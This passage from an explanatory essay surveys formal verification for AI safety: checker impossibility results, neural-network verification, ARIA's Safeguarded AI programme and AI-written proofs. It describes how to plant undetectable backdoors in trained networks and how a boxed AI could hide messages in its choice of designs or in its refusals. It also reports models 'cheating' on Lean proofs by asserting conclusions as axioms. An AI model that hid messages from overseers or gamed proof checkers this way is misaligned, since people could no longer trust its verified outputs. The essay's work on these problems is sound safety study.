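Agarwal illustrates the statistical barrier with a system that has one parameter, θ. Given a number *x* between 0 and 1, the system outputs 1 if *x* is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range, so θ must be at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only when *x* is between 0.04 and 0.06. A checker that tries no input in that interval gets the same answers from both systems, so it must give them the same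 verdict. A sound checker must therefore refuse to certify either.

She also calculates how wide a range of aligned systems such a checker must refuse. Trying *n* inputs leaves a gap at least 1/(*n* + 1) wide somewhere. If the limit for θ is in the middle of that gap, the checker must refuse every aligned system whose θ lies in the lower half, a range at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)) wide. For example, if it tries the nine inputs 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and the limit is 0.05, it refuses every aligned system with θ between 0 and 0.05.

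But under Agarwal's definition, a checker receives the system itself, which here is a single number, θ. The checker can read θ and compare it with 0.05, and this method is sound, complete and almost instant. Her proof limits the number of inputs a fast checker can try, then assumes the checker learns nothing in any other way. She says the statistical barrier would remain even if the model were far simpler or the checker had unlimited computing power, but the one-parameter system is a counterexample to both claims.

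Agarwal's experiment uses a checker that reads the parameters. She trained a network with two inputs and 32 neurons to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. She then applied interval bound propagation, which takes a range of values for each input and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain the output. The Linux verifier tracks ranges in much the same way. The method proved the requirement for a square covering 49% of the region, and so for infinitely many inputs, without testing any of them. For a square covering 64%, it could neither prove nor disprove the requirement. For the whole region, it could guarantee only that the output is at least 0.0002.

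She takes this failure as confirmation of the statistical barrier, but two other explanations are likelier. The ranges may be too wide, or the network may break the requirement. It got only 95% of a grid of test points right, and if any of the mistakes lie in the region, a sound checker should not certify it.

If a famous conjecture in computer science is true, the semantic barrier alone still implies that no checker for neural networks can have all three qualities. This does not refute guaranteed safe AI, because its verifier may reject safe systems and so gives up completeness. Agarwal recommends that anyone who claims an AI is safe should state which of the three qualities the claim gives up, and which inputs, error rate and specification it covers. She also points out that Rice's theorem does not apply to today's language models, because they read a limited amount of text and calculate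 with limited precision, so the result that matters for them is the difficulty of verifying networks.

### The question that an AI can't answer

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the qualities in their title. Unlike the verifier in the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues, their system may answer "don't know". They define the terms as follows:

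- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim.
- It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an *AGI* if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving that problem too.

Their proof uses a program that asks the AI about itself. In the simplest case, the AI, called A, always gives an answer to the question of whether a program stops:

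```
G():
    if A(G) answers "it stops":
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

If A answers "it stops", then G loops forever and A has made a false claim. A safe system never makes false claims, so A must answer something else, and G stops. Anyone who trusts A therefore has a short proof that G stops, but A cannot give the correct answer. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the argument to an AI that may fail to answer at all. Giving the AI an extra rule for G doesn't help, because the improved AI has a new G of its own.

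Two further versions bring the result closer to the narrower guarantees. The first concerns the decidable question of whether a program stops within some number of steps T. For any T, there is a program with a short proof that it won't stop within T steps, but A must answer "don't know" unless it can itself run for almost T steps. Limiting the running time therefore avoids the halting problem but not this theorem. The second version replaces certainty with probability. A may decline to judge a program, but if it estimates the probability that the program stops, it is never off by more than 0.25. If A always finishes, there is a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99%, but that A must decline to judge.

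So the theorem does apply to particular systems, time limits and probabilities, but it shows only that the systems can't answer some contrived questions. If a guardrail uses A to decide which programs an agent may run, and blocks whatever A declines to judge, the agent can't run G. Guaranteed safe AI is meant to ensure that a system does no harm, which doesn't require the system to solve every problem that people can.

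The definition of AGI is also so strict that people fail a version of it. Suppose G asks a mathematician called Maria whether it will stop, then loops forever if she says yes and stops otherwise. If Maria never makes a false claim, she can't say yes, so G stops. Everyone who trusts her can prove this, but she can't say it without making it false. Panigrahy and Sharan claim only that for each safe and trusted system there is a problem that people can solve and it can't, not that people reason better than AI in general.

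They also use "safe" more narrowly than its ordinary meaning, to mean making no false claims. An AI could meet this definition while accurately explaining how to make a poison, and fail it by misstating the height of a mountain, which is usually harmless. They say that less strict definitions may be good enough in practice, and that a safe and trusted system could still solve "a vast number of interesting instances". They add, more speculatively, that programs that call on an AI to judge themselves may stop being far-fetched as AI systems become more general.

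### Why neural networks are hard to verify

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking a neural network against even a simple requirement is NP-complete. A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is quick to check and a fast method for solving the problem would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Agarwal's semantic barrier rests on this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP. Unlike Rice's theorem, the 2017 result holds for finite networks that always stop, which are the kind of system that companies build.

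The networks in question consist of neurons that add up their inputs, each multiplied by a parameter, and output the total if it is positive and 0 if it isn't. If we write max(0, *z*) for such a neuron, and use 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", neurons can do logic:

*a* and *b* = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1)

*a* or *b* = 1 − max(0, 1 − *a* − *b*)

A network can therefore test whether a set of yes-or-no choices meets a long list of conditions, such as that no teacher in a timetable has two classes at once. Checking whether the network can ever output 1 then determines whether a timetable that meets all the conditions exists. A method that could quickly check any network could therefore quickly solve any problem of this kind.

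The task is hard because we don't know in advance which neurons are on (giving a positive output) and which are off. If we did, the network would reduce to a simple formula, and finding its lowest value would be easy. But a network with 300 neurons has 2^300 combinations of on and off, or about 10^90. Fewer inputs make the task much easier. In Agarwal's experiment, each neuron switches along a straight line in the plane of the two inputs. Since 32 lines cut a plane into at most 529 pieces, an exact check of her network would need at most 529 small calculations.

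Practical tools combine ranges with case-by-case checking. Suppose a network has one input *x* between −1 and 1, its output is max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*), and the requirement is that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so adding the ranges only shows that the network's output is between 0 and 2. But if *x* is at least 0, the second neuron outputs 0, and if *x* is at most 0, the first does. The network's output is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the requirement. A tool keeps dividing the problem like this until it has a proof, finds an input that breaks the requirement, or runs out of time.

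Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. As in the contest for ordinary software, a tool may leave a problem undecided. It gets 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. The problems for the 2025 round, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe, included these:

| Network | Parameters | What a tool has to prove |
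|---|---|---|
| Power-grid planner | 4,000 to 680,000 | Its plan breaks the grid's physical limits by no more than a set tolerance |
| Predictor of the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Its estimate stays within an expected range for given ranges of sensor readings |
| Small image classifiers of the transformer type | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing every pixel value by up to 1/255 doesn't change the label |
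| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changing some or all of the 150,528 pixel values slightly doesn't change the label |

Researchers set these problems, and tools don't solve all of them. Of the networks on the list, the transformers are the most similar to today's language models. Their designers made them shallow and narrow so that the tools might be able to handle them. These transformers label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The requirements are also modest, since most concern small changes to one known input and none resembles "do no harm".

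Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 neural network verification competition, up from seven the year before, and α,β-CROWN won both times. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026) still call the verification of neural networks an open problem "despite significant efforts".

Ladner and colleagues also describe a problem that faster tools would not solve. Many methods reason as if the network calculated with exact numbers, but real computers round. In earlier years the organisers allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that broke the requirement only approximately. One tool could then prove that a requirement held while another gave a counterexample to it, and both could be counted as correct. Now a counterexample can refute another tool's proof only if its input meets the stated conditions exactly and the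 network's output, as calculated by one fixed piece of software, breaks the requirement. Ladner and colleagues admit that borderline cases may still depend on which software runs the network.

The hardness result is about the networks that are hardest to verify, so designers can try to build easier ones, just as they can write programs that are easier to verify despite Rice's theorem. The result still threatens a guarantee about a particular AI more than the theorems about arbitrary programs do, because a network trained only for its abilities may well be hard to verify, and checking it case by case could take longer than anyone can wait.

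### Backdoors that nobody can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that a company hired to train a network could hide a backdoor in it. The company could then change the network's decision on any input by altering the input slightly.

Their first method uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Suppose the network decides on loan applications. The company adds a component that looks for a valid signature in the last digits of the figures on the form and reverses the decision if it finds one. The customer can test as many applications as they like, but without the key they have practically no chance of finding one that triggers the backdoor. Someone who examined the network's contents might still notice the extra component.

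The second method also defeats that kind of examination, for certain simple types of network. The company follows the normal training procedure but chooses the procedure's random numbers in a special way. If a certain mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe, nobody with a realistic amount of computing time can tell whether the network has a backdoor, even with all its parameters and training data.

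Unlike Agarwal's statistical barrier, this result applies even when the checker can read the entire network. If a fast checker certified honest networks of this type much more often than tampered ones, people could use its verdicts to tell the two apart, which is impossible. So any fast, sound checker that receives only the network must refuse nearly all the honest ones too.

The method requires the company to control the random numbers, so a customer can prevent it by supplying them and verifying that the company used them. This is another reason to build safety in from the beginning, as Melo and colleagues recommend, instead of inspecting a finished network. The customer could also leave the network unverified and check each output, as in the code-translation example. That doesn't work for the loan unless the bank can first write down exactly what makes a lending decision correct.

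## Can the world model and the specification be trusted?

Even if a bank could write down exactly what makes a lending decision correct, a proof that its computer lends correctly would rely on both that rule and a model of the computer. If either is wrong, the bank can lend badly even though every step of the proof is valid. This objection does not depend on any theorem from computability theory.

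### Rowhammer

Suppose a computer keeps a 0 in one memory cell to record that the current user isn't an administrator. Engineers want to prove that an untrusted program can't change it. Their model of memory assumes that a cell keeps its value until an instruction writes to it. They read the program and find that it writes only to the two adjacent cells. Given that rule, it follows that the 0 will stay a 0.

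A 0 stored in a real computer's memory may turn into a 1. Ordinary memory stores each digit as a tiny electric charge that leaks away, so the computer restores it many times a second. A program that accesses the neighbouring cells fast enough can disturb the charge so much that the cell changes before the next refresh. Security researchers call this attack rowhammer, and MIRI uses it as an example on its website for *If Anyone Builds It* when warning that proofs about a computer can fail. The memory safety that the Linux verifier establishes also depends on cells changing only when a program writes to them. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have hacked formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware.

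Engineers who know about rowhammer can correct the model. Under a better rule, a cell may hold any value once programs have accessed its neighbours more than a certain number of times since the last refresh. Until then, it keeps its value unless an instruction writes to it. The proof about the untrusted program then fails, and a sound checker refuses to run the program. But a checker that uses the old rule cannot discover that the rule is wrong. MIRI fears that a superintelligence would find such gaps before people do.

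Tegmark and Omohundro would also verify the hardware, starting from the laws of physics. They expect that running unapproved software on a verified chip would be as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. This is true only if the model of the chip includes every physical effect that an attacker can use.

Omohundro defended the approach in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors. He pointed out that engineers always have to simplify the world, and that chip designers follow rules that give them strong guarantees. He wrote that proofs about the software are enough if an attacker can use only a system's intended digital channels, but that protecting against physical attacks requires a model of the device and goes beyond today's common practice. Rowhammer doesn't fit this division, because the attacker uses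 only ordinary memory instructions but the damage is physical.

Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), raised a more radical doubt, that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that today's theories are accurate under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. This answers Goertzel well, but it doesn't address rowhammer, which broke no known law of physics and exploited an effect that the simplified model left out. Dalrymple and colleagues would like to derive simplified models from physics by proof, which they expect to take an immense amount of computation.

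### Models that are vague but correct

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes the general case against such guarantees, and most of the objections Ammann quotes come from it. Dickson argues that proofs will apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Ammann accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but replies that a model can be inexact and still correct. A model that implies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 49.

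She gives the same reply to Dickson's claim that a guarantee would require detailed and complete data about the starting state of the world. To show that a dam won't overflow, an engineer needs an upper limit on the water flowing in, not the location of all the water. The reply works wherever somebody knows a limit that is correct and low enough to be useful. Dalrymple and colleagues had conceded that physics alone can't supply such facts in every case. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on what human cells are like.

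Ammann's own example of a good simplification is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to model, and the researchers represented it well enough with three extra springs. The robot can beat most people, and misjudging a bounce only loses it a point. But she notes that nobody has proved a limit on the model's error, so the example shows that simple models can be useful, not that they are sound.

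Dickson also points out that when engineers verified software for the Perseverance lander, they proved nothing about the landing itself, which could still have failed because of a defective transistor. Ammann agrees that the systems people have verified so far are simpler than the ones she has in mind, and that verifying them takes a lot of labour. She expects AI assistants to help people write the models, but accepts that others may reasonably doubt how soon this will happen. Dickson worries that only a superintelligence could help enough, and that this would be too late.

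He also expects guarantees to last only "over short periods of time". Ammann has a better answer to this, the black-box simplex architecture, which adds a simple backup controller to the AI. The checker then only has to establish that the backup could still recover after the AI's next step, not that the AI's whole plan is safe.

Suppose the AI controls the tap of a water tank that overflows at 100 centimetres, and the water can rise by at most 5 centimetres a second. The backup takes 3 seconds to shut the tap, during which the water may rise by another 15 centimetres, so the backup can prevent an overflow from any level up to 85. If the checker allows the AI another second of control only when the level is at most 80, the tank never overflows, however long the AI runs and whatever it does.

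The proof covers unlimited time with a one-second lookahead. But it depends on the limits of 5 centimetres and 3 seconds, and the chance that one of them stops being true grows with every day of operation.

Finally, Dickson asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, and accepts that people would also need assurance that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

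### When caution rules out too much

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a popular software-testing tool, said that the safety proofs Tegmark and Omohundro want for DNA synthesisers would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. According to Ammann, Dickson thought that predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating an entire human body molecule by molecule.

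Ammann replies that a proof could guarantee that a virus can't infect people without predicting how ill somebody will be. It would be enough to compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and show that no pair lets the virus in. Each comparison involves a patch of the cell's surface only about 100 nanometres in radius. She admits that the test would also ban some helpful gene therapies, and that her wider plan for using it is too hard for current technology. The test also covers only infection, so a DNA sequence that codes for a poison could pass.

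In his reply to Hatfield-Dodds, Omohundro describes a simpler scheme in which a safety board would list the permitted sequences and the machine would make nothing else. He says that he and Tegmark "certainly weren't proposing" an automatic way to determine which sequences are safe. But their paper describes design software that would produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans", so Hatfield-Dodds had reason to read it that way. The list is much easier to enforce than the original proposal. But every new medicine would have to wait for the board's approval, and the guarantee would be only as good as the board's judgement, including about what somebody could make by joining two permitted sequences.

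Electricity supply, which Ammann considers a good use for guaranteed safe AI, shows how expensive caution can be. Suppose each of a million households has a 3-kilowatt kettle that is on 1% of the time. If the model allows every household to do anything at any moment, the grid's operator has to be ready for all the kettles at once, which would take 3,000 megawatts, or several large power stations kept in reserve. Average demand is 30 megawatts, and if the households act independently, the chance that demand exceeds 32 megawatts at a given moment is less than one in a billion.

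The second model is far more useful, but it is wrong at half-time in a cup final, when everybody gets up at once. The AI could also make it wrong by sending households messages about cheap electricity. Ammann says her approach suits problems where individual behaviour averages out, but is much less suited to problems that depend on particular people.

### Modelling human psychology

A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anybody could produce a sound model of human psychology, or specify that an AI won't exploit it. The question is hard to avoid because Ammann herself says guaranteed safe AI is meant for systems that may be unsafe to talk to, since they could model and manipulate people. She also concedes that the approach isn't a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety.

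If the model allows every possible reaction to a message, hardly any message is provably safe. Silence isn't provably safe either, because a person who gets no reply might go for a drive and hit a cyclist. A verifier using this model can't distinguish a museum's opening time from an invitation to join a cult. Designers would have to declare silence acceptable without proof, and the AI could never do anything but stay silent.

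Another reader suggested a less extreme assumption, that people are safe from any message of fewer than N bits, for some number N, because a very short message leaves an AI too little room to say something irresistible. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A choice among 1,024 approved messages carries 10 bits, while English has roughly one bit per letter, so a freely written 100-letter sentence carries around 100.

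Ammann's post already contains a way to restrict an AI to one bit. People give it a problem and require proofs that its solution is correct and that no other solution is. The AI can then only give that solution or decline. Dalrymple, in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), described how this might work for designing a face mask. Requirements on cost, weight and efficiency would leave many acceptable designs. If there were 40 places where either of two shapes would do, the AI could choose among 2^40 (about a trillion) designs and hide a 40-bit message in its choice. Dalrymple would add perhaps 50 tie-breaking rules, such as preferring the smoothest shape, until only one design was left.

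The AI can still choose when to refuse. If engineers give it a problem every night for 30 nights, there are 2^30 patterns of answers and refusals, about a billion. The reader who proposed the limit therefore understood it as a limit on how often people use the AI. The reader also noticed that the AI could send information through the time or energy it takes to answer, and admitted that nobody knows a safe value for N. Ammann would accept a looser version of her rule that limits the information in the choice of solution instead of permitting only one answer.

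The number of bits in an AI's answer measures how freely the AI can choose it, but not how much depends on the choice. An officer who asks whether a radar signal is a missile receives only one bit, yet a false answer could start a war. A proof that the answer is correct would remove that danger, if such a proof were possible. But a refusal to answer might still frighten the officer into assuming the signal is a missile.

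### Specifying that an AI does not manipulate

A perfect model of psychology would still leave the problem of saying what manipulation is. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the closely related rule that a chatbot should never give harmful advice. Harm often depends on remote facts about the world, so the rule requires a very detailed world model. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful avoids this, but then people need a reliable way to read its beliefs. Simple rules against manipulation run into similar trouble:

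| Rule for the AI | What it wrongly forbids | What it wrongly allows |
|---|---|---|
| Never change what a user believes | Telling a traveller that her train is cancelled | Encouraging a user's existing delusion |
| Make only true statements | Writing a story | Choosing only the facts that will scare a user into selling his house |
| Never say anything it believes to be harmful | Very little | Harm that it doesn't recognise, or that people can't find in its beliefs |
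| Give only provably unique answers | Nearly all conversation | A refusal at a damaging moment |

Designers could measure a proxy for manipulation, such as whether users later report feeling pressured. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a proxy can work well in normal situations and fail once an AI optimises for it. Human salespeople whose customers feel no pressure may well be honest, but an AI that searches for the best-scoring wording could find forms of pressure that people don't notice.

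Another option is to specify the safety of the whole system, as with the self-driving car. For a bank's chatbot, a designer might require that no customer can send more than £1,000 to a new recipient within a day of talking to the chatbot unless a member of staff has phoned to confirm the payment. Software can enforce this rule without a definition of manipulation, but the rule limits only one kind of damage. Ammann similarly prefers to list, for each use, the situations a system must avoid rather than everything people care about.

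### Monitoring the assumptions

Hatfield-Dodds objects that proofs about a world model haven't solved the problem but have "just moved it around a bit", since people now have to believe that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the effort asking directly what might go wrong. Ammann repeats Dalrymple and colleagues' reply that a world model at least makes the assumptions explicit. Rowhammer supports both sides. It violates the assumption that a memory cell changes only when an instruction writes to it. Stating that assumption doesn't make it true, but it lets a hardware engineer object to it and a monitor test it.

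This is runtime monitoring, which the self-driving car uses to detect a wet road. In the memory example, the computer could store a short code with each group of cells and recalculate it whenever a program reads them. If one cell has changed, the codes don't match, so the computer can catch the change even if nobody knew about rowhammer. The check fails if the attacker changes several cells in a way that keeps the code correct, or if the computer acts on the false value before comparing the codes.

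Monitors work best when a model goes wrong gradually. If water that was supposed to rise by at most 5 centimetres a second starts rising by 6, and the monitor notices when the level is 70, the backup will stop it at 88 or below. If a pipe bursts and the water rises by 40 centimetres a second, the tank overflows before the tap can close. A more sensitive monitor reacts earlier but raises more false alarms. With ten checks a second and a false alarm in one check in a million, there is a 58% chance of at least one false alarm on any given day, and each one switches control to a backup that is safer but less useful.

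Manipulation is difficult to handle because restoring a backup can't make a person forget a message they have read. A bank can hold a payment for a day while somebody checks it, but a monitor could detect a change in a user's beliefs only after the AI had caused it.

In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea that would be "entirely pointless" if people really had a guarantee. But the proofs are conditional, and the monitor is useful because it tests whether their assumptions hold. The comment is still a reasonable objection to the word "guaranteed". A system with a monitor is provably safe while its assumptions hold. If they fail, whether the monitor detects the failure in time usually depends on facts that nobody has proved.

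### What the advocates concede

Hatfield-Dodds also argued that large neural networks have too many parameters to reason about, and that proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact are irrelevant. Ammann and Omohundro largely agree about the parameters, so they would check only what large models produce. They still think that AI will make proofs much easier to produce, and that verified software and infrastructure would be valuable even if nobody verified anything more ambitious. Hatfield-Dodds agrees that improving software security would be great, but considers useful sound models of the wider world infeasible and has asked for a demonstration.

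His more serious charge is that advocates talk about closed, well-understood settings when arguing that the method is feasible, but about powerful AI in general when arguing that it is necessary. One of Ammann's readers asked what fraction of economically valuable work would fit a rule of provably unique answers. Dalrymple's estimate, in his 2026 interview, was tasks that produce 5% to 12% of GDP. People would also have to audit the definition of a hazard reliably, and nobody could converse with the AI in its box.

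He still thinks that such a system is technically possible, with proofs that a disaster is unlikely "if science is true". But he no longer expects it to be ready in time to serve as the main protection against dangerous AI, and he doubts that governments and companies would all agree to use it. He would now concentrate on narrower claims. To protect people from an engineered disease, for instance, he would verify that a factory run by a superintelligent AI makes only protective masks, rather than try to verify that a genetic sequence is harmless.

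## What has been verified so far?

Engineers have been proving narrow claims like these about real software since the 2000s. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that seL4, a small operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, never does anything its specification doesn't allow. The specification states what each kernel operation should do. The proof implies, for example, that no request from a program can crash the kernel or make it write past the end of a block of memory. The work took about 20 person-years, nearly half of which went into general tools. The researchers assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a few hundred lines of lower-level code worked correctly.

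The US defence research agency DARPA later put verified software on real machines and had people try to break in. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, a programme thesis from May 2026, that seL4 and other verified components held up under sustained attack, including on a manned helicopter. She adds that the effort needed for proofs has historically scaled poorly with system size.

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, and a wrong translation can introduce errors into a verified program. Xavier Leroy and colleagues therefore wrote CompCert, a compiler for C, and proved that the instructions it produces do what the C program specifies, provided the program has a definite meaning. The proof covers infinitely many C programs, but it doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem because the compiler never has to judge whether the programs it translates are safe. The work took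 six years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested widely used compilers with randomly generated programs and found faults in every one. The faults they found in CompCert were in parts the proof didn't cover.

### Controllers that contain neural networks

Katz and colleagues, who proved in 2017 that verifying neural networks is NP-complete, also verified parts of an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. The system's 45 networks, with 300 neurons each, took in the positions and speeds of two aircraft and chose between five pieces of advice, such as a weak left turn. Katz and colleagues proved, for instance, that within stated ranges of measurements, one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching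 from the left. They also found an input that violated another requirement.

These proofs are about advice. Proving that a drone that follows the advice will avoid a collision also requires a world model, because the outcome depends on how both aircraft move. One method uses a certificate, here meaning a quantity that provably shrinks at every step until the system is where it should be.

Suppose a network keeps a drone level. If the drone is tilted by *x* degrees, then a tenth of a second later its tilt is 1.2*x* − *u*, where *u* is the network's correction. Without a correction, any tilt grows by 20% at each step. Suppose a verifier proves that for every tilt of up to 10 degrees either way, the correction is between 0.4 and 2 times the tilt. Each new tilt is then at most 0.8 times as large as the old one, so a tilt of 10 degrees falls to about 1 degree or less after ten steps. The verifier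 examines only one step, but the result covers flights of any length. Real networks rarely output exactly 0 when the tilt is 0, so engineers usually prove only that the tilt enters a small band around 0 and stays there.

The factor of 1.2 comes from the world model. If a damaged propeller raises it to 1.5, a network that corrects by 0.4 times the tilt lets the tilt grow by 10% at each step, although the proof about the network is still valid.

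Finding a suitable quantity by hand is hopeless for a system with many interacting parts, so researchers now train a second neural network to serve as the certificate. Ammann considers such neural certificates promising for systems like power grids, where proving directly that a network keeps the grid stable may be infeasible. Checking a certificate takes much less work than finding one, as with Necula's proof-carrying code.

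Existing methods for verifying an AI while it learns are still limited. Delgrange (2026) reviews them in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* and writes that they need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, need to know exactly how the system behaves over time, or don't scale to large problems. He proposes that agents learn a model that a verifier can analyse, and keep measuring how far it can be trusted. In his example, a delivery robot trained in a warehouse's main corridor finds a shortcut. Its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe only because the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified. This is a research agenda, and Delgrange doesn't claim to have built such an agent.

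### The Safeguarded AI programme

Guaranteed safe AI was supposed to have a large public demonstration. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government body that funds ambitious research, backed a programme called Safeguarded AI with £59 million and made Dalrymple its director. According to Ammann, the programme originally aimed, in early 2024, to show that the most advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. This was also meant to help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that lets through only what it can verify.

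ARIA divided the work into three areas. Mathematicians and programmers would build tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. A non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning between the start of 2026 and the end of 2027, according to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*. Other teams would apply the results in particular industries.

By April 2025, nine teams were working on applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two of the teams. One was developing guarantees for AI that manages business processes, using probabilistic models and an existing verification tool. The other, SAGEflex, was working on the electricity grid. Millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries could shift their demand to suit the supply, but there are too many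 for a central controller to manage. AI agents that learn to cooperate might manage them, but the Oxford team says a lack of safety guarantees has kept the industry from using such agents. The team planned to write safety specifications and a set of test problems.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area before choosing anyone to run it. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought many of the abilities ARIA was about to pay for would soon arrive anyway. When he told colleagues that he would probably select none of the applicants, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping, and the chief executive agreed. The £18 million went to the mathematical tools.

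ARIA also changed the programme's applications, dropping a planned second round of funding for physical systems such as energy grids and moving the focus to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Ammann took over as director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says the applications were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to offer AI than a general-purpose chatbot, but rapid progress had since falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

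These are reasons of timing and politics, and they don't show that the method fails. But the programme no longer focuses on putting powerful AI behind a gatekeeper, the part closest to the 2024 paper. The projects on physical systems are running to their planned end, and Ammann hopes to return to such systems as the tools improve. In its account of one of these projects, on drug supply chains, ARIA mentions interviews with more than 80 professionals, a library of mathematical models, and a choice of promising uses, all of which come before any guarantee.

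Dalrymple's first choice for a demonstration was a verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to communicate over dedicated wires but now often use the internet, where attackers can reach them. In a later version of *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles. A separate team then attacks each system. These attacks are a sensible way to look for mistakes in the proofs' assumptions, which no proof checker can find.

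### How well AI writes proofs

Dalrymple's prediction that general-purpose models would soon be good at proofs has held up well. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, with Tegmark among the authors, gave off-the-shelf language models 12,504 formal specifications. For each, the model had to write a program and get a proof that it meets the specification past a checker. They used three languages:

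| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus (for Rust programs) | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver fills in much of the proof, while in Lean the model has to supply more of the steps. The problems also differ between languages, so the differences in success rates don't come from the languages alone. Adding a plain-English description of each task made no significant difference. On the narrower task of getting an existing Dafny program through the verifier, the best result rose from 68% to 96% within a year.

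Scores from September 2025 are already out of date. VERINA is a benchmark in which a model writes the code, the specification and the proof in Lean. Logical Intelligence claims on its *Aleph Prover* page that its own system scores 100% and a competitor's scores 96.8%. These are a vendor's figures, but they suggest that VERINA can no longer separate the best systems. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) also uses Dalek Bench, which is closer to an engineer's job because a model must complete or repair proofs inside an existing codebase.

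Some of the strongest evidence comes from cryptographic software that people already use. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, a system that verified the library curve25519-dalek in 11.4 hours for $466.99 in model fees, without changing the code that runs. People had to supply a set of trusted facts and the contracts, which state what the library's functions must do. CryptoProver also verified a widely used implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher against its published standard. That proof covers the portable version of the code, but not the faster versions for particular processors.

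*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports an average verification cost of a few dollars per line of Rust code, though this varies widely between algorithms and models. At three dollars a line, verifying a program as long as seL4 would cost about $26,000, whereas verifying seL4 took 20 years of skilled labour. The comparison is rough because the parts of a kernel share a lot of data, which makes them harder to verify separately than cryptographic routines. The paper also reports that models still try to "cheat". In Lean, for example, an author can declare the desired conclusion as an axiom and then prove it in one step, so a reviewer has to check which axioms a proof uses.

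People still contribute ideas to the harder proofs. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help verify the part of the Move programming language that checks how programs share data. Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, reports that this took 27 working days and 39,000 lines, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey had to find the new proof strategies himself.

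### The Signal proof

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a much larger proof about the code that encrypts messages in the chat application Signal. Signal keeps changing its keys during a conversation, so that someone who steals one key can't read earlier messages and eventually loses access to new ones. DeepMind's AI agents proved that the code has properties like these, even when an attacker temporarily gets into a device. The proof covers the compiled instructions that a processor runs, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

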